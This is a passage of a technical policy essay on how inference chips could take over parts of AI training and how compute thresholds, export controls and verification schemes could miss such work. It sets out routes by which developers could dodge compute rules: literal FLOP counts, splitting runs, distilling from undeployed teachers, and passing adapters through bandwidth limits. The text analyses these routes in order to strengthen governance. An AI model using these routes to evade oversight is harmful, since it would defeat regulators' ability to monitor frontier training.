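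Training can leave the main weights unchanged. *Training Specialist LLMs on Your Phone* (2026) describes a method that keeps a model's 4-bit weights fixed and searches over a small set of added values. On Countdown with a 3-billion-parameter model, it scored 16.25 percentage points higher than the reproduced results of a method that changes the 4-bit weights. The added values increased memory use by about 9% and the time per token by 11–15%. A chip like Taalas's HC1, with hard-wired weights and SRAM for adapters, could in principle train its own adapters this way, so hardware that can't run a backward pass may still be able to fine-tune a model.

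These methods also need very little communication. Machines that share the random seeds need to exchange only scores, and each can then reconstruct the changes. Malladi and colleagues note that a seed and 20,000 two-byte numbers, about 40 kilobytes, are enough to recreate the fine-tuning of a 66-billion-parameter model. Inference machines could cooperate on such a run over ordinary internet connections.

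### Reinforcement learning on separate machines

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers (rollouts), a program or another model scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Writing the answers is ordinary inference with fixed weights, so the machines that do it need no gradients or optimizer state. They send text and scores to the training machines and receive new weights after each update.

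If a system generates four tokens for each token it trains on, generation takes $4 \times 2N = 8N$ operations and training takes $6N$, so generation accounts for 57% of the total of $14N$. With $k$ generated tokens per trained token, the share is

$$\frac{2k}{2k + 6} = \frac{k}{k+3},$$

which is 25% for $k = 1$ and 77% for $k = 10$. Systems can generate more than they use because a group of answers that are all right or all wrong gives GRPO nothing to compare. Some also cancel the slowest attempts. Other steps lower the share. In *INTELLECT-2* (2025), for example, the trainer recomputes the probability of each token before the update. This adds $2N$ operations per trained token and would reduce the 57% to 50%.

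Generation's share of the machines can differ from its share of the operations, because generation spends much of its time waiting for memory while training keeps the arithmetic units busy. *OrchestrRL* (2026) describes a test with a 14-billion-parameter model in which 40 NVIDIA H800 GPUs handled generation and 32 handled training. In *T1* (2026), a report on training a model to work in a computer terminal, about half of the devices ran inference. Generation took about 16 minutes per step and training about 41. The report says the two overlapped, but its total of 57 minutes is their sum, so the overlap may have saved less time than the report suggests.

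In an earlier configuration of T1, generating rollouts with one inference copy of the model took 58.9 minutes of a training step that lasted about 60. Using three copies on the same hardware cut generation to 19.6 minutes and the whole step to about 23. In a simple system that runs training and generation on separate GPUs, the training GPUs sit idle until the last rollout arrives. *RolloutPipe* (2026) proposes starting to train on each group of answers as soon as it is complete. Other systems let the generating machines use weights that are one update old.

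The two sides can also use different chips. *RollArt* (2025) describes training on H800s, which are strong in arithmetic, and generating on H20s, which NVIDIA built for memory bandwidth. *Prorsa* (2026) divides generation itself, so that one set of machines processes the prompts and another generates the answers. This could suit photonic chips, which handle prompts better than token-by-token generation.

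The machines also don't have to be in one place. INTELLECT-2 was trained across machines around the world, and inference workers could join or leave without interrupting training. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes a small CPU program that collects rollouts from standard inference servers and sends new weights to those servers. An accelerator that could run such a server and accept new weights could contribute to a training run, even if it could only do inference.

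Reloading weights would be much less of a problem for analog chips here than in pre-training. By the same estimate as before, rewriting 14 billion phase-change cells takes 7 seconds, while each of T1's steps took nearly an hour. A run of 1,000 updates would use up at most a tenth of a flash cell's life and far less of a phase-change cell's. If training changes only an adapter, the main weights can stay in place and the rollout machines need only the new adapter, so even HC1 could generate rollouts.

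Noise is the more serious obstacle, and Li, Ferro and colleagues already had to lower it in their simulated reinforcement learning. The trainer also has to account for the difference between its own weights and the noisy weights used to generate the answers. Long answers are also difficult because attention over them would stay digital.

The digital cluster still runs the backward pass and the optimizer, and it stores the master weights. In the example with four generated tokens, it does 43% of the arithmetic, or $4.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP in a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP.

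### Synthetic data and distillation

A model can also learn from another model's output. With synthetic data, a teacher model writes text and a student trains on it. In distillation, the student learns to reproduce the teacher's probabilities for each next token, and the text itself can come from anywhere. Both need only forward passes from the teacher. If the teacher has $N_T$ parameters and the student $N_S$, the teacher's share of the compute is

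$$\frac{2N_T}{2N_T + 6N_S}$$

when the student trains once on every token. A teacher of the same size as the student does 25% of the work, and one ten times as large does 77%. Discarding poor text raises the share. If the student trains on only a quarter of what an equally large teacher writes, the teacher does 57%. Training several times on the same text lowers it.

Büchel and colleagues used both techniques to convert Phi-3-mini for analog hardware. By the estimate given earlier, running the original model took 40% of the conversion's compute, and inference machines could have done that part.

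Training the student sometimes needs no backward pass either. Sarkar and colleagues converted a 7-billion-parameter model to 8-bit integers, after which it could solve none of the GSM8K test problems. They then used EGGROLL to bring its probabilities closer to the original model's, and it could again solve some of them. An analog chip might use the same method to adapt a model to the chip's errors, without the simulated noise and GPUs that hardware-aware training needs.

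Generating synthetic data places the fewest demands on the hardware. The teacher's weights never change during generation, so weight-stationary and even hard-wired chips are suitable. At 10,000 tokens per second each, 1,000 HC1 chips would generate a trillion tokens in 28 hours, although an 8-billion-parameter teacher has limited value for a frontier student. The text can be stored, so generation and training can happen at different times and in different places.

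Some noise is tolerable when a program can check the answers. Based on Phi-3-mini's simulated GSM8K scores, the analog version would have to generate about 12% more answers than the digital one to get the same number of correct solutions. Errors in text that no program can check would reach the student model.

### What remains for the digital cluster

The shares below count arithmetic and assume that the inference hardware can hold the model.

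| Use | Share for inference hardware | Left to a digital cluster | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-only pre-training | Nearly all | Master weights and updates | Far worse than backpropagation, or limited to very small models |
| Curvature estimates in pre-training | Extra work | The whole ordinary training run | Emulated, up to 1.5 billion parameters |
| Forward-only fine-tuning | Nearly all | Little or nothing | Up to 66 billion parameters on GPUs |
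| Rollouts, four tokens per trained token | 57% | Backward pass and updates, 43% | In regular use on separate GPUs |
| Synthetic data, teacher ten times as large | 77% | The student's training, 23% | Needs only ordinary inference |

Digital inference chips with enough memory and suitable software could handle the last three of these uses today. Analog and photonic chips cannot yet, mainly because they can't hold large enough models. If they become able to run frontier models, as the argument for compute rules assumes, they will also be able to generate synthetic data, and those that accept new weights or adapters will be able to generate rollouts.

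The premise that inference hardware adds little to training therefore holds for pre-training large models, which still needs a digital cluster to compute gradients, but it is wrong for reinforcement learning and for training on another model's output. In those cases the digital cluster may do less than half of the work, and inference hardware can do the rest even if no one works out how to train on analog devices.

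## Rules that count training compute

Laws in the European Union, California and New York impose duties on developers of AI models whose training took more than a set number of operations. US export rules restrict chips above a set speed. All of these rules use units taken from digital hardware, which causes little difficulty as long as frontier training stays on GPUs and similar chips. If a training run is partly analog or optical, the operation count could differ several-fold depending on how a regulator interprets the rule.

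### Why regulators chose compute

Computing power is easier to control than the other inputs to AI, argue Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and share, while chips are physical objects. They name four useful properties:

- **Detectability.** Large training runs often need thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a lot of power.
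- **Excludability.** A government can keep chips out of a buyer's hands.
- **Quantifiability.** Developers can measure and report how much computing power they use, and others can check it.
- **Concentrated supply.** A few companies dominate chip design, manufacturing and the lithography machines that manufacturing needs.

Analog chips are excludable, like digital chips, because they are physical objects. Detectability depends on size and power use, which most analog and photonic designs aim to reduce.

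The other two properties depend much more on digital chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to monitor and control AI chips, reports that NVIDIA's H100 already has counters for floating-point operations and instructions. Such counters would miss nearly all of a crossbar's work, because a crossbar executes no instruction for each multiplication. On supply, Ansari cites a count of fewer than two dozen factories that could make chips below 14 nanometres in 2023. Lee and colleagues built their resistive array on a 130-nanometre process, which many more factories can run. But a hybrid machine would still need advanced digital chips beside its arrays.

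Sastry and colleagues list progress in hardware among the limits of compute governance. They recommend that governments periodically revisit which computing technologies they control.

### What the thresholds count

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations in total. The developer must then assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, though it can contest the presumption. The Act's recitals count pre-training, synthetic data generation, fine-tuning and other work meant to improve the model before deployment, which would include reinforcement learning.

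The European Commission's guidelines for providers of general-purpose models (2025) offer two ways to estimate total training compute. A developer can multiply the number of chips by their running time, peak speed and average utilisation. It can also calculate the number of operations from the model's design, which for a transformer gives roughly $6ND$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. The guidelines accept an error of up to 30%.

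California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at $10^{26}$ "integer or floating-point operations". The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and has the same threshold. The version the legislature passed in 2025 also covered some models distilled from a frontier model, if their compute cost more than $5 million. Later amendments brought the law close to California's.

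The US federal government had its own reporting threshold of $10^{26}$ operations under Executive Order 14110, but it revoked the order in January 2025.

| Rule | Threshold | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | Synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $10^{25}$ FLOP | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| California SB 53 | $10^{26}$ operations | Counts | Counts | Not mentioned |
| New York RAISE Act | $10^{26}$ operations | Broadly as in California | Broadly as in California | Broadly as in California |
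| US export controls | Speed of the chip | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |

Whether a rule counts the compute used to generate synthetic data can determine whether a model exceeds the threshold. Nemotron 3 Ultra's pre-training took about $6.6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP by the $6ND$ estimate, which is below the EU threshold. Suppose a teacher model of the same size had generated 80 trillion tokens, and the developer had kept a quarter of them as the full set of 20 trillion training tokens. Generating the 80 trillion tokens would take another $8.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP and bring the total to $1.5 \times 10^{25}$, which is above the threshold.

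California's wording is more ambiguous. It names reinforcement learning without distinguishing between generating rollouts and updating weights, so the natural reading counts the compute for both. It doesn't name synthetic data, so a developer could argue that text written by another model is an input to training, like text from the web, and that the compute used to generate it doesn't count.

Distillation is also a problem for any compute total that covers only one model. Ansari gives the example of a developer that trains a large teacher model above the threshold, never deploys it, and sells a distilled student model that stays below it. Under the EU's rules, the student's total would include the compute used to generate text with the teacher, but not the compute used to train the teacher, which would count toward a different model.

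### Export controls and the speed of a chip

US export controls apply to the hardware, whether the buyer wants to train models or run them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) restricted sales of advanced chips to China, citing weapons design, military decision-making and surveillance. The first version measured chips in trillions of operations per second. Companies objected that "operation" was undefined, and the bureau agreed.

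The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced that measure with total processing performance (TPP):

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times \text{bit length}.$$

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions, where one step computes $A \times B + C$. The bit length is the length of the longer input to the multiplication, and the total covers all processing units on the chip. The main threshold is a TPP of 4,800, which a chip reaches with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 also falls under the strictest control if it has at least 5.92 TPP per square millimetre.

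This formula suits a crossbar better than a count of floating-point operations does, because each device in the grid performs one multiply-accumulate. A chip with 64 crossbars of 256 by 256 weights, like IBM's Hermes, would perform 42 trillion multiply-accumulates per second if each crossbar finished a matrix-vector product every 100 nanoseconds. With 8-bit inputs, its TPP would be 671. It would need about seven times as many crossbars to reach 4,800.

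The 2023 text lists in-memory processors among the covered chips, next to GPUs and neural processors. But the entry applies only to integrated circuits with "one or more digital processing units", and its notes don't define that term. The entry doesn't seem to cover a purely analog chip. It could cover Hermes, which has small digital units, if Hermes were fast enough, but whether the crossbars would count towards the total is unclear. The phrase "all processing units" suggests that they would, but an exporter could argue that only the digital units' speed matters because the entry is about digital units.

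If the optical operations counted, Neurophos's planned core of a million elements at 56 gigahertz would have a TPP of 448,000 with 4-bit inputs, about 93 times the threshold. If only the digital circuits counted, the figure would depend on the electronics around the optical core and might be far lower.

The bureau assumes the highest speed that the manufacturer claims, so a start-up could bring its own chip under the bureau's controls by advertising a high speed. It is harder to deal with a chip when the manufacturer gives no figure, and *A Growing Yard*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that makers of ordinary processors often don't report speed in trillions of operations per second.

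The density test also seems not to cover analog chips made on older processes. It counts only the area of logic chips made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind used in advanced processes.

Two other entries cover unconventional computers. One covers analog and hybrid computers, but only if they contain a chip that exceeds the main limits. The other covers "neural computers" and "optical computers" at any speed, and requires a licence for some destinations. It distinguishes neural computers by their hardware's ability to modulate the weights of its connections "based on previous data". An array that trains in place fits this description much better than an inference chip with fixed weights. An optical computer must have logic elements based on "directly coupled optical devices". Many photonic processors convert light back into electronic signals after each layer, so they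 may not qualify.

The wording has changed somewhat since 2023. A rule in the Federal Register (2025) added a note to the main entry for chips. Exporters must still state the total TPP of each item when they apply for a licence, according to a copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile last checked for updates in August 2026.

### One hybrid run under two readings

Suppose a developer trains a transformer with 200 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens. By the $6ND$ estimate, the run takes $2.4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. The machine is a hybrid like the one described earlier, in which digital chips compute only the weight gradients, a third of the total FLOP.

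A literal reading counts only the floating-point operations that a circuit executes. The digital chips execute $8 \times 10^{24}$, so the run stays below the EU threshold. A functional reading counts the multiplications and additions in the mathematics, whatever hardware performs them. The same run then totals $2.4 \times 10^{25}$, more than twice the threshold.

The gap would widen if the arrays also collected the gradients, as in IBM's AGAD algorithm. At short contexts, the digital share would fall to about 1.2%, or $2.8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. Under the literal reading, such a run could total about $8.6 \times 10^{26}$ operations before its digital part exceeded $10^{25}$.

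The EU text gives some support to a literal reading, under which analog operations don't count, because it defines a floating-point operation as one involving floating-point numbers and a current through a resistor involves none. Integer arithmetic on digital chips has the same problem. Sarkar and colleagues pre-trained a small network with 8-bit integer weights, and a strict count of floating-point operations would miss much of that work. California's wording covers integer operations but doesn't solve the problem with currents. A regulator could point out that integers enter a crossbar through its DACs and leave through its ADCs, but no integer operation takes place in between.

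Even so, the functional reading is stronger in the EU. The Commission's second method starts from the model's design and gives $2.4 \times 10^{25}$ regardless of the hardware used. A developer that reported only the digital third would be far outside the permitted 30% error. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, and the Act lets it consider the cost, duration or energy use of training in place of a count of operations. SB 53 has no counting method, but it requires the state's technology department to review the definitions every year and recommend changes.

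The functional reading works well for hardware that imitates ordinary matrix multiplication, but less well for less conventional devices. Each pass through the random matrix in Wang, Müller and colleagues' optical processor could count as four trillion operations, although nobody can train the matrix's entries. The vibrating metal plate that Wright and colleagues used as a layer performs no multiplications that anyone could list. For such devices, a regulator would have to estimate how much digital computation would do the same job, and several different estimates could be defensible.

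The EU and California count a 4-bit multiplication the same as a 32-bit one, while the export formula gives the 32-bit one eight times the weight. Neither approach accounts for noise in analog operations. In Wu, Gokmen and colleagues' simulations, analog training needed about 80% more compute to match digital training, so a model trained on analog hardware could be less capable than one trained digitally with the same compute.

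### The case that the rules keep their hold

If frontier training does need digital clusters, these ambiguities hardly matter, because the developer knows how many parameters and tokens it used and the two EU methods should give similar totals. A run of $10^{26}$ FLOP would occupy 30,000 GPUs for 96 days at the speed assumed earlier. Few organisations can pay for a cluster of this size, and it is hard to hide.

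The duties also apply to the model and its developer rather than to the hardware that runs it. A model that crosses the threshold during training remains covered even if the developer later moves it to phase-change memory, hard-wires it into a digital chip or encodes it in glass. Regulators could identify the developer without knowing anything about the inference hardware. This is the strongest support for the last step of the argument for compute rules, and the spread of inference chips doesn't weaken it.

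A partial failure of the hardware limit would not immediately defeat the rules either. Ansari cites an estimate that training compute for frontier systems has doubled about every six months. At that rate, if hybrid machines cut the countable share to a third, frontier runs would regain their earlier digital total in less than ten months. The 1.2% share would be more serious, since regaining that total would take over three years, but nobody has shown that AGAD works at anything near that scale. Lawmakers could also change the wording to include equivalent operations.

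Fixed compute thresholds have two problems even on purely digital hardware. First, training compute is growing rapidly, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU threshold to $10^{26}$ and review it periodically. Second, better algorithms let developers reach a given level of ability with less compute, so the same threshold can miss capable models.

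### Checking the totals

Ansari finds that the EU and the UK, like the US under its revoked order, rely on compute totals that developers report themselves, with no independent technical way to verify them. Splitting a run between cloud providers makes checking harder. An analysis that Ansari cites shows how a developer could disguise the training of BLOOM, a language model that took $5.8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, as 58 separate runs of $10^{22}$ FLOP.

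Ansari assesses 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement, but does not adapt any of them to optical or neuromorphic (brain-inspired) hardware. Several would transfer badly:

- Secure meters that count floating-point operations on the chip have no working prototype even for GPUs. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years for wide deployment.
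- Software that recognises training from power use, network traffic and activity in the chip has reached 95% accuracy on digital machines whose users don't try to evade it. Its signals would look different on a hybrid, where most of the arithmetic leaves no trace in the digital cores.
- Power readings can reveal a large cluster, but converting them into operations requires knowing how efficient the hardware is. If an analog chip used a tenth of the energy per operation, an inspector who assumed GPUs would underestimate its work tenfold.

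An analog chip could in principle have its own meter, a counter at a crossbar's converters that records how many vectors pass through. Each vector through a 256 by 256 array corresponds to 131,072 operations. The counter needs little circuitry, but makers would have to build it in and protect it from tampering. It would not work for devices that pass signals from layer to layer without converting them. Physical inspection, which Ansari rates as deployable now, works on any hardware that the inspectors can identify.

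*Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal, 2026) addresses unconventional chips most directly. It argues that compute thresholds don't apply to neuromorphic systems, which compute with brief pulses only when something happens, and that export controls may not cover the chips at all. Some of these chips also keep changing their weights during use, which makes training harder to separate from inference.

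The main example, IBM's NorthPole, doesn't support the claim about measurement very well. NorthPole is a digital chip that multiplies integers, so its operations are easy to count. Sixteen cards ran a language model with 3 billion parameters at 28,356 tokens per second. At $2N$ operations per token, where $N$ is the number of parameters, that comes to about $1.7 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second. Its energy efficiency was 72.7 times that of an H100, but NorthPole was handling 28 requests at a time and the H100 only one, which leaves much of the GPU idle.

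Kashif and colleagues propose that chipmakers publish the energy their chips use per output on a standard test. These figures would help compare inference chips, but would not measure how much computation went into training a model. They also want rules to distinguish between architectures, for example by whether a chip's weights stay fixed, and want chips to have built-in audit logs or energy limits.

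Their most useful idea for separating training from inference is a weight-change ratio:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{weights changed during a period}}{\text{all weights on the chip}}.$$

Many neuromorphic chips can raise a one-bit flag when a learning rule changes a weight, so an auditor could sample the flags without seeing the weights. A chip that only runs a fixed model would raise no flags. In the phase-change training experiment, at most about 0.1% of the weights changed per image on average, but an auditor would clearly detect that over a few hundred images.

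The ratio would reveal a chip that trains a model in place, even one sold for inference, but not a chip that generates rollouts or synthetic data for a model being trained elsewhere, because that chip's weights stay fixed while it runs.

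## What training rules miss when inference hardware spreads

A training rule applies to the developer that makes a model. Even if training stays on digital clusters and regulators can count every operation there, the rule doesn't limit who runs a copy of the weights, how many agents (copies that carry out tasks on their own) an actor runs, or how long each copy computes on a problem. Cheap inference hardware makes it easier for more actors to run copies, to run many agents, and to run each copy for longer.

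### Copies and agents

Someone who downloads or steals a model's weights needs no training cluster, and the developer's duties do not apply to them. Hard-wiring the model into a chip would involve a chip factory, which a government might notice. Running it on programmable analog chips would leave less evidence, particularly if the model can be moved to them without retraining.

The number of agents that can run depends on inference capacity alone. A thousand chips as fast as Taalas's HC1, which runs a model with only 8 billion parameters, would produce 10 million tokens per second. That is enough for 200,000 agents if each writes 50 tokens per second. The model's training compute is the same whether one agent runs or 200,000.

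Weaker models can also catch up with stronger ones after training. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, cites a method that brought a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters level with OpenAI's o3-mini by combining many attempts at a problem. The paper argues that safeguards on closed models work only while those models stay ahead of open ones, because otherwise a malicious user can switch to an open model.

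### Ord's two branches

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argues that the consequences of spending more compute on inference depend on when developers spend it.

Some risks shrink if developers spend their compute at deployment. When each task takes 100 times as much inference, the same chips can run only 1% as many copies, so a new model has less immediate impact. Stolen weights are also worth less, because the thief still has to pay for inference. But cheap inference hardware weakens both effects. A tenfold fall in the cost of inference allows ten times as many copies and makes theft more worthwhile. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, a reply to Ord, points out that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability already falls fast.

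Ord makes an exception for misuse that involves only a few tasks, such as finding information for a chemical or biological weapon. Someone attempting this can use a huge amount of inference on each task, so more models become good enough to be dangerous.

Oversight of infrastructure also weakens in this branch, because inference can run in many small data centres. Compute thresholds weaken too, because extra inference can make up for less training. In Ord's example, a model trained with $10^{24}$ FLOP performs like one trained with $10^{27}$ by using 10,000 times more inference. Ord doesn't call for dropping thresholds, since the most capable models will probably still use a lot of training compute. He suggests testing models with large inference budgets, or adding a lower threshold for models whose post-training prepares them for long reasoning.

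In the second branch, developers use the extra inference during training. A model given more inference can produce better synthetic data for training the next model. Ord is more concerned about repeating the process, which he calls iterated distillation and amplification. Developers use extra inference to improve a model's answers, train a new model to give those answers without the extra inference, and then start the cycle again.

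DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by using its network to guide a search through possible moves, then training the network to predict what the search would choose. Within 72 hours it won 100 games to zero against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days its rating was 5,185 with search and 3,055 without. The lower rating is about the level of a professional player, so much of the benefit of search had passed into the weights. Go has a clear winner, though, and Ord notes that no laboratory has visibly made the method work for language models.

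Training rules handle this branch better on paper, because EU law counts inference during training towards the total. But a company could complete several rounds without releasing anything, and Ord reads the EU threshold as requiring oversight only when a model goes on the market. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) cites a legal analysis that disagrees, finding that the Act covers internal use with narrow exceptions. However, nobody has worked out how those duties apply to inference.

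### The price of a tenfold saving in training

In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) tested the first branch against public benchmark results. He wrote the paper during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to superintelligence development, enforced partly through compute thresholds.

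He grouped models by estimated training compute and by the number of tokens they generated, then averaged the ten best scores in each group. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, models trained with about $10^{25}$ FLOP reached 70% with 111,300 tokens, while those trained with about $10^{24}$ FLOP needed 1.6 million. He estimates that cutting training compute tenfold requires 25 times as much inference (1.4 orders of magnitude), though his two token counts differ by a factor of only 14 (about 1.2 orders of magnitude). Both figures fit an earlier estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson of one to two orders of magnitude.

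He concludes that thresholds remain useful, because models with more training compute scored higher at every token budget and all models showed diminishing returns. He thinks this slightly weakens Ord's example, but the exchange rate hardly weakens it. If each tenfold saving in training compute requires 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference, making up the difference between $10^{24}$ and $10^{27}$ takes about 16,000 times more inference, close to Ord's 10,000. The disagreement is over whether additional inference keeps improving results up to that point.

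The evidence on that point is thin. The exchange rate comes from one score on one test, and training compute is an estimate for most closed models. The groups also contain different models, so newer training methods may explain part of the gap. Ruiloba Portilla left out repeated sampling, in which a system makes many attempts and keeps the best. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that apparent plateaus can come from the test itself, because limits on time or on the number of turns stop a model from using more compute productively.

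Counting tokens instead of operations also overstates how much compute the substitution takes. If parameters grow with the square root of training compute, a common rule of thumb, the smaller model has about a third as many parameters and needs about a third of the compute per token. Using 14 to 25 times as many tokens then takes only 4.5 to 8 times as many operations.

The effect of the exchange rate also depends on how many questions a user needs answered. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so if the token counts cover one pass through the test, they come to about 560 tokens per question for the larger model and 8,100 for the smaller one. If the smaller model has 50 billion active parameters and the larger one 158 billion, the smaller model uses about $6 \times 10^{14}$ more FLOP per question but saves $9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP in training. It would have to answer about 14 billion questions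 before the extra inference compute cancelled out that saving. A company with a popular product could reach that number, but someone planning an attack would not.

The trade-off varies with the task. Ruiloba Portilla compared two OpenAI models released on the same day, one trained with nine times as much compute as the other. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests customer-service agents, the smaller one gained more. On hard tasks, inference therefore seems a poorer substitute for training, although each of these gains was estimated from only two data points.

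He finds Ord's second branch harder to dismiss. The cost of running standard benchmarks at a given score fell by a median factor of 73 per year, though other ways of averaging gave factors from 27 to 32,000. Cheaper reasoning makes synthetic data cheaper, but we cannot tell from these figures whether any laboratory has used such data to improve the models that generate it.

By the 1.4 estimate of the exchange rate, a chip that makes inference ten times cheaper lets a user spend the same money and match a model trained with about five times as much compute. Analog chips may not save that much on long chains of reasoning, because digital attention uses a growing share of the energy as the context gets longer. They would be better suited to many short attempts at the same problem, the form of inference scaling that Ruiloba Portilla left out.

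### The "inference gap"

*The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi's paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, describes three problems with rules that focus on training. A model below the training-compute threshold can match frontier models by reasoning for longer. Safety tests at one inference budget are a poor guide to how the same model behaves at a larger one. And auditors often cannot see a model's reasoning, or cannot trust that the visible reasoning produced the answer.

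The main example is DeepSeek-R1, which took about $3.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train, below the EU threshold, and matched the reported results of a leading model, OpenAI's o1. It is unclear how much inference contributed to this match, because R1 also went through reinforcement learning and OpenAI has not published o1's training compute.

The paper also warns that agents can use far more compute than their model's training did. That can be true of all the agents together, but a single task uses far less. Five hundred calls to R1 with 50,000 tokens each would take about $2 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP, roughly one two-millionth of its training compute. A single dangerous task would therefore not stand out by its compute use.

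The second problem is the most useful one for regulators to work on, because the remedy needs no new science. Caparelli Piochi proposes testing models at the largest inference budget that users will have, declaring that budget, and logging the reasoning in high-risk uses. The declared budget is reliable only when the provider runs the hardware, since anyone with an open model on their own chip can let it run for as long as they like. Tests of open models should therefore assume a budget well above today's, because the weights will still be in circulation when inference is cheaper.

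Other controls on inference have the same weakness. *Beyond Training* assesses 20 of them and finds that 15 rely on technology already in commercial use. But those ratings apply to major commercial providers, and Ansari rates none of the 20 as adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself.

### The H20

A rule that limits arithmetic speed, which matters most for training, can leave inference unrestricted. NVIDIA's H20, designed for China after the 2023 export controls, is an example. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, about 15% of the H100's figure, and its TPP of 2,368 is about half the main export threshold. But its memory delivers 4 terabytes per second, compared with 3.35 for the H100. Generating text usually depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic speed, so the H20 can match or beat the H100 at that task.

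Supporters of a ban argued that this made the H20 valuable for the kind of computing that reasoning models need. H20s can also help with training by generating rollouts, as in the RollArt system. Buyers can even train models directly on H20s, though it takes nearly seven of them to match the arithmetic speed of one H100.

Supporters of H20 sales, including NVIDIA, pointed out that American companies could buy much better chips. They also argued that a ban would give the Chinese market to Huawei and push Chinese developers away from American software. This second argument depends on how soon Chinese makers could replace the H20 and whether China would let its companies keep buying it.

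The US government changed its policy on NVIDIA's H20 more than once. In April 2025 it required a licence for the H20 and for chips with similar memory or interconnect bandwidth, citing the risk that they would end up in Chinese supercomputers. In July it told NVIDIA that it would grant licences, and in August NVIDIA agreed to pay the government 15% of the revenue from the sales. By then Chinese regulators were questioning the chip's security and discouraging companies from buying it, and few sales followed.

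In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a much stronger chip that suits both training and inference. The rule that followed in January 2026 opened case-by-case review to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes per second. Memory bandwidth matters for inference, but the government set both limits high enough for the H200 to qualify, ending a distinction between training and inference chips that had lasted about two years.

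Export controls also depend on controlling the supply. A photonic computing laboratory in China, reported in June 2026, is an early sign of supply outside the present rules, although a laboratory is far from a product. Waveguides for telecom light are several hundred nanometres wide, so photonic circuits don't need the most advanced lithography, which chipmaking controls restrict most tightly. The electronics around them may still need it.

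### Chips made unfit for training

One response is to use chips that run models efficiently but train them badly, an option Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. A country could fill a data centre with such chips to show that no large training run was taking place there. They rate the feasibility as medium, meaning that fewer than 200 experts could probably solve the technical problems in a year. They estimate that designing and introducing the chips would take one to four years, assuming political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. They report low confidence in most of their ratings.

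Labeling a chip for "inference" does not prevent its use for training, as training on Amazon's Inferentia2 showed. Scher and Thiergart therefore want chips that are inefficient at training by design. Some weight-stationary hardware already is. Nobody can update the main weights of a hard-wired chip, and new firmware cannot make phase-change cells last longer. An inspector could also check that an analog chip lacks the extra converters or switches needed to multiply by the transposed matrix.

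There is no assurance that SRAM chips with digital arithmetic will be used only for inference. Hybrid machines might also be usable for training, because the digital circuits they use for attention could help with it. Even a hard-wired chip could be used to train an adapter with forward passes alone. A data centre full of chips that can only do inference could still run stolen models, hundreds of thousands of agents or very long computations.

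### Slow links between chips

Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about limiting the bandwidth between groups of chips. They rate limits in the networking equipment as highly feasible within one to two years. They rate links fixed during manufacture as moderately feasible, within three to five years.

The idea relies on training having to move far more data between groups of chips than inference does. In one example, groups of 128 H100s each hold a copy of Llama 3.1 405B. To train together, each group must send and receive about 810 gigabytes of gradients every 6.2 seconds, or 131 gigabytes per second in each direction. For inference, each group needs to move at most about 85 kilobytes of tokens per second, roughly 1.5 million times less.

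Distributed training can reduce the first figure. If groups exchange gradients 100 times less often and compress them 100-fold, they need only about 13 megabytes per second. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest a limit of 1 megabit (125 kilobytes) per second, which would slow even this kind of training about 100-fold. Loading the model through such a link would take 75 days, so operators would get a brief fast connection, perhaps once every 48 hours, which would need close supervision.

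The limit would suit weight-stationary hardware. A hard-wired chip never loads its main weights, and an analog chip loads them rarely. Inspectors could therefore leave the slow links in place nearly all the time, which would remove the riskiest part of the scheme.

But the bandwidth limit blocks only training that exchanges large gradients. It has to let text through, including rollouts and synthetic data. An 84-megabyte adapter, the size used for Llama 3.1 8B, would pass in about 11 minutes, fast enough for reinforcement learning with hour-long steps. The 40 kilobytes that can recreate a forward-only fine-tuning run on a 66-billion-parameter model would pass in a third of a second. Monitoring software has a similar problem, because it can tell training from inference only if the two look different. Ansari warns that the distinction may stop being a reliable boundary as training and inference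 converge.

### MIRI's proposed agreement

The most restrictive proposal covers inference chips as well. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted it at MIRI around a coalition led by the United States and China. It sets three thresholds:

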